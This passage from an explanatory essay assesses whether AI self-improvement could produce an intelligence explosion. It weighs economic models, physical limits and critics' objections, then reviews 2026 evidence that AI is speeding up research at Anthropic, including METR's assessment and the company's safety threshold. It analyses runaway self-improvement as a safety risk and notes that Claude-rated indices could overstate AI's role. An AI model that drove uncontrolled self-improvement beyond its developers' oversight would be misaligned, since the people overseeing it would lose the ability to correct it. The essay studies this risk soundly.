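Whether a shortage of computing would stop the loop depends on how well extra researchers can make up for it. They might design experiments more carefully or try out more ideas at a small scale. But every idea may eventually need a large test, in which case extra researchers would only lengthen the queue for computing.

Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, or σ. The table shows what happens to total research effort when AI multiplies research labour but computing stays the same, assuming that the two start out equally important:

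| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times the effort | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 2 times | 32 times | 266 times |

When σ is below 1, labour and computing are complements, and no amount of labour can raise research effort above a certain level (double, in this example). A software explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find over time, which is implausible. When σ is above 1, labour and computing are substitutes, and growth is explosive if λ is greater than β, as before.

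Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data consisted of 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, that would suggest computing can substitute for labour.

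Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. They first measured the total computing available for research, which gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times as much computing per employee when wages double relative to the price of computing. They then measured how many experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

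The first result supports the possibility of a software explosion and the second counts heavily against it, but neither is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did. The first result also depends on how they calculated the price of computing. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the level that separates substitutes from complements.

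The first version is closer to the truth if tests on small models reliably show what will work on large ones and researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from them. The second is closer if important ideas often work at a small scale but fail at a large one.

### Physical limits

Thorstad's fourth reason is that he expects limited resources and the laws of physics to eventually hinder any method of improving AI. For example, engineers have made some transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, densely packed chips are hard to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

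Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later a neuroscience company, made a similar argument in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. He argued that a computer that could design faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but the size and speed of computers are limited, so people would end up with the same machines they would have built anyway, somewhat sooner. He concluded that there would be no singularity.

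As with Modis's S-curves, a limit rules out endless growth but may lie far above human ability. Today's chips are very far from the theoretical limit. Nvidia's H100 uses about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation, roughly 15 million times the Landauer minimum for erasing eight bits. Even with the usual multiplication circuits, an ideal chip could use about 160,000 times less energy than the H100. Practical obstacles such as heat and the cost of factories will matter long before chips reach that limit, and they are the stronger part of Thorstad's argument. They have less force against a loop that improves software on existing chips.

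Software has limits as well. Ord lists several levels at which an explosion could stall. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of program. A system might also lack training data for skills that people rarely write about.

### Linear gains from exponential computing

Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He relies on work by the economist Neil Thompson and colleagues, who looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, people used exponentially more computing power, but performance improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence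 had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and it is unclear what that could mean.

Ord partly answers this when discussing measurement. Chess and Go players are usually ranked by Elo score, a logarithm of playing strength. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every decade multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold each decade. This progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in odds. The reply works for chess and Go, but other measures, such as weather forecast accuracy, may not be logarithmic.

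Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared after his paper, is one candidate. However, Ord warns that it behaves somewhat like the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. That average becomes infinite once a system's success rate on a certain kind of task reaches 100%. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on METR's kind of task, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

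The labour version of the growth model avoids much of the problem because it depends only on how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing. Twice as many equally intelligent researchers count as twice the labour. But the model can't show that any of those researchers would become far more intelligent than people, so it gives more support to the claim that progress could keep accelerating than to the claim that superintelligence would follow.

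### How short can a generation get?

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps, because developers have to build, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Generation time is the length of one such step. Ord shows that a vertical asymptote, which he calls singular growth, requires two conditions:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit before some date.
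2. Ability eventually passes every level, however high.

The first condition, that the generation times have a finite sum, is very demanding. If every generation takes at least a day, only finitely many can occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so a vertical asymptote is impossible even if ability grows a millionfold per generation. Generation times that shrink towards zero may still not shrink fast enough. For example, generations of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on add up to more than any number of years. The gain per generation hardly matters, because the same small gain each time would be enough if the generation times had a finite sum.

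The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described the best-known example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

By the end of the fourth year, computers would be infinitely fast. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips:

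| Years from the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum | Speed if every doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 5.7 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 8 |

The three-month minimum removes the singularity. Once development time reaches that minimum, growth is exponential, at sixteenfold a year. After six years, computers are about a thousand times as fast as they would have been at the old pace. Three months is very optimistic for a new generation of chips, and Solomonoff assumes that every part of the work speeds up with the computers, which ignores bottlenecks and the rising difficulty of research. But the example shows that growth can be very fast even without a singularity.

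Growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching an asymptote. If ability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and so on up to 120% in the twelfth, it would rise about 310-fold in a year. Even if this pattern continued forever, ability would be finite on every date. In the simple equation with Aʳ, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote, so someone who relied on it could easily mistake this pattern for a coming singularity. Ord considers acceleration without an asymptote the normal case when generation times have a minimum.

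Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time, meaning the time one round of AI self-improvement takes. Some rounds take seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software that feeds it instructions, but they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Better training methods take months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord finds it quite plausible that AI progress will speed up as machines take over from people, settle into very fast exponential growth and finally level off. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

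His analysis also implies that no measurement over a few years can confirm or rule out an asymptote, because whether growth has one depends on its whole future course. An estimate of r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but r may change as AI improves.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches related conclusions using a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The number is the boost an AI improvement gives to later research, divided by how much harder it makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 6%, but only half of that gain survives testing and deployment, and the next improvement is 2% harder to find. The number is then 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. Because it is above 1, the effects of the improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. They grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, however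 many researchers there are, so the length of the cycle limits the speed of the explosion.

In Burtsev's model, a larger research budget can speed up progress without moving the number above 1, so rapid progress does not prove that there is a self-amplifying loop. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Companies can pass the threshold together when none has passed it alone. If each of two companies gets 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, the number for the pair is 1.1. Within one approach to AI, rising difficulty eventually pushes the number back below 1, although a new approach could raise it again.

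### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence is situational. A brain works well only with a suitable body, environment and culture, and a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. Most of what people can do also comes from books, tools and other people. No individual has ever designed a machine more intelligent than themselves, and Chollet thought a single AI somewhat cleverer than a person would not manage it either, because the task would take a civilisation, which changes slowly.

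Yudkowsky replied the same year that human brains have done very well in situations they did not evolve for, such as spaceflight. Chimpanzees would not build rockets in any environment, so differences between brains matter greatly. Chollet's point about civilisation is stronger, but it applies less to current AI than to the lone machine he had in mind. Companies train AI on much of what civilisation has written down and can run many thousands of copies that share their results, so an AI research workforce would resemble an institution more than an individual.

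Chollet's other main argument is that science already improves itself by producing better research tools, yet its progress has not accelerated explosively. He judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, although the number of scientists had grown exponentially. His explanations for this include duplicated work, the difficulty of keeping up with other people's results and the rising difficulty of new discoveries.

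This argument is much like Thorstad's argument from Bloom and colleagues, and the reply is partly the same. Better AI software supplies more AI labour, but better physics doesn't produce more physicists in the same way, so the history of science doesn't show what would happen if results turned directly into research labour. Chollet's description of progress as "linear" also depends on a personal judgment about how important discoveries are. Someone who judged chips by how much each generation improved everyday life might call their progress linear too, although their capacity grew exponentially. For a feedback loop, the relevant measure of an advance is how much more research it makes possible. If each advance in AI made possible only a fixed amount of extra research, however advanced AI already was, Chollet would be right to expect no explosion.

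### How large would an explosion be?

Even if r is above 1, growth might soon run into a limit. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, again hold hardware fixed. They combine uncertain estimates of how much software progress would speed up when AI first takes over the research, what the returns to further research would be, and how far software is from the best anyone could achieve. They also allow for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. For returns they use the ratio λ/β, which they also call r. Its value differs from that of 1 + λ − β, but both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β.

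They think it about 60% likely that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would fit in more than ten. A model produced these probabilities from their guesses about inputs that nobody has measured well. They expect far less acceleration than Bostrom's calculation, which reaches infinity in eighteen months, but governments and safety researchers would still have much less time to react.

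Better historical data may not narrow these estimates much, because staff, computing and software have all grown together at AI companies. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes targeted experiments instead, and Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials. A company could, for example, give similar research teams different amounts of computing, or give some of them many more AI assistants, and compare how much each team improves the same model.

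## Measurements of AI doing AI research

The experiments that would settle these disputes have to take place inside AI companies. So far the companies have mostly published simpler figures on how much of their code AI writes, how much of their research it leads and how fast their models improve. To support the runaway claim, such figures would have to show that AI is speeding up AI research and that each better model speeds it up further.

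### Why a high share can mean a small speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours: 40 for writing code, 30 for waiting while experiments run, and 30 for choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. If AI writes 90% of the code, the researcher might spend four hours writing the rest and six hours checking the AI's work. The project would then take 70 hours, making it only 1.43 times as fast.

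The share can also rise with no gain in speed. If the AI writes another 2,000 lines for charts and small tools that nobody would otherwise have made, its share reaches 97% and the amount of code triples, but the project still takes 70 hours. If every later project also takes 70 hours, research is faster than it used to be but is no longer accelerating.

### Code written by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. People wrote only some of the other lines, and other automatic tools produced the rest. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Companies count in different ways,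 so these shares are not strictly comparable.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies a large gain. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each project still needs as much of that work, instant coding would at most double the number of projects they finish, and so the amount of code they produce. An eightfold rise would mean that the other work has also sped up, or that people have moved to projects that use more code. In every economic model he considered, coding agents let each researcher get more than twice as much done.

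Kwa's calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. The 2,000 extra lines in the example would violate that assumption because they add code without adding research. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him and that only Claude has checked his math.

Anthropic has asked its staff directly, too. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a true fourfold gain very unlikely, if it means that AI helps as much as having employees do everything four times as fast, including meetings. By October, employees were claiming to be about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal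 model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

There are good reasons to distrust these answers. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions, and criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

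### Research led by AI

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company calculated it:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed types.
2. A Claude model investigated how people and AI carried out each type.
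3. A separate Claude model rated each type on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work at this level, which rose from under 1% of the total in February to about 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

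Claude models both investigated and rated the work, so any tendency to overrate AI's contribution could have affected the result twice. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. A type of work counts only once AI leads it rather than collaborates on it, so a modest improvement could move many types past that threshold at about the same time. The index is still better evidence than lines of code because it covers choosing and interpreting experiments, but it does not measure speed.

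OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. In October, the company estimated that its agents succeeded at only about a third of tasks that take people four to eight hours, so the system needs a lot of supervision.

### Has progress sped up?

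The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

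METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

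The result also depends on when the change is assumed to have begun. In April, Anthropic analyzed its own index and found that progress had sped up 1.86-fold if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6, though the later start left only a very short period to measure.

METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. On the simplest reading, this means that if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training computation.

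Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

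Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises further weaknesses that METR names. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used as a baseline. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in the conclusion.

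Public data show much less acceleration. Epoch's index of the best released models has risen fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These findings are compatible with METR's, because METR's estimate includes three unreleased models that are better than any released one. But they mean the case for a recent acceleration depends heavily on one company's private data.

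### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, so that the company makes two years of progress in one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by then Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The company's assessment changed quickly during 2026:

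| Date | Document | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report | Research is significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times as fast, with no sustained doubling due to AI |
| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times as fast |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
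| 10 November | Amended prospectus for its stock market listing | The company has met the threshold |

The 1.5 figure comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares the last two documents. Anthropic based its November determination on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on observations of current models. This may be sensible for a safety policy, since precautions take time to prepare, but a forecast is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than a measurement.

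METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, even though Anthropic was about to sell shares and might have had a reason to exaggerate how fast it was improving.

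Even a true doubling would not show that the loop can sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition much like Burtsev's, that AI's contribution to research must outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress. They judge that the feedback loops in AI development are strengthening but cannot yet keep progress accelerating on their own.

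### Learning from its own output

One suspected limit on the loop is "model collapse", in which a model gets worse after training on its own text. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews the evidence for it. Each generation of the model misses some of the rarer patterns in its training data, so the next generation learns from a narrower sample.

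A simple example of the effect is fitting a bell curve to 100 measurements, drawing 100 new measurements from that curve, and repeating the process. With the standard maximum-likelihood method, the variance (a measure of spread) shrinks by 1% per round on average. About 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and no step in the process can restore what has been lost.

Models also have trouble correcting themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which language models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback often made their answers worse. The gains from Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts, level off after a few rounds.

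The main counter-evidence is that outside checks are often available. The chess program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in 2017 by playing only against itself, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Mathematical proofs and computer programs allow similar checks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement works best with formal proof checkers and worst when a model judges itself. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoid collapse if developers add generated data to the original human data instead of replacing the human data with it.

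Much of AI research can be checked in this way. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make the code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without failing a set of tests. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that real training would not speed up nearly as much, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. But the comparison between models is fair, and it shows very rapid progress on a kind of work that AI research needs.

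By analogy with von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system can fully improve itself only if it has access to an adequate description of its own workings. They find no evidence that language models have such access. This may limit a single model that rewrites itself, but it is a weak objection to the loop inside AI companies, where AI systems doing research can study a model from the outside and train a successor, much as human engineers do.

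### Choosing what to work on

The other suspected limit is research judgment. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in July 2026, when they gave AI agents two open-ended questions from unpublished AI research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

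Chen and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of telling whether a result is right from that of deciding which questions are worth answering. Better checking can help researchers with the first, but a proof checker can confirm a theorem whether or not anyone needs it.

Anthropic's counter-evidence comes from 129 moments in real research sessions when a person chose the wrong next step. Anthropic showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with the person's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, released five months later, better 64% of the time.

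The improvement is informative, but Anthropic chose moments when people had made mistakes, so the 64% does not mean that the model has better judgment than the company's researchers. In 127 other moments, when the person's next step had been good, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a quarter of all decisions were like the first group and the rest like the second, a model with these win rates would win 31% overall.

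A more ambitious experiment gave agents an open problem in AI safety, using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed and designed all the experiments. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents could also tell from the score whether an idea was working, which researchers often can't do when choosing a new direction.

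Anthropic argues that AI agents' weak judgment might not matter much, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, a few people could choose directions for many agents. But the work left to people could then become the bottleneck, and Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### What would show an explosion under way?

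Researchers would need to follow the loop of AI improving AI through several generations. After each new model is built, a company could give it to some research teams and the previous model to similar teams, with the same computing budget, and compare how long they take to make the same improvement. The company would also have to estimate how much harder the next improvement is.

Suppose each improvement takes 20% more research work than the last. If each new model makes research 50% more productive, every step takes 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 times as long as the one before. If each model makes research only 10% more productive, every step takes about 1.09 times as long:

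| Step | Time with a 50% gain per model | Time with a 10% gain per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.8 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 | 3.8 months | 7.1 months |
| 4 | 3.1 months | 7.8 months |

AI could be writing nearly all the code in both cases.

The steps have to be the same size for this to work, and benchmark points may not be. Burtsev suggests measuring the cost of a fixed set of research tasks, done to a fixed standard at fixed prices:

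improvement = average over tasks of ln(original cost ÷ present cost)

The measure rises by about 0.69 each time the cost of every task halves. A company that tracked it could see whether each halving took less time than the last, and could use the comparison between teams to see how much of the change was due to AI.

A one-off gain from coding agents could explain the single rise in pace that METR has found at one company. Several rises in a row, with staff and computing held constant, would be much harder to explain without a feedback loop.
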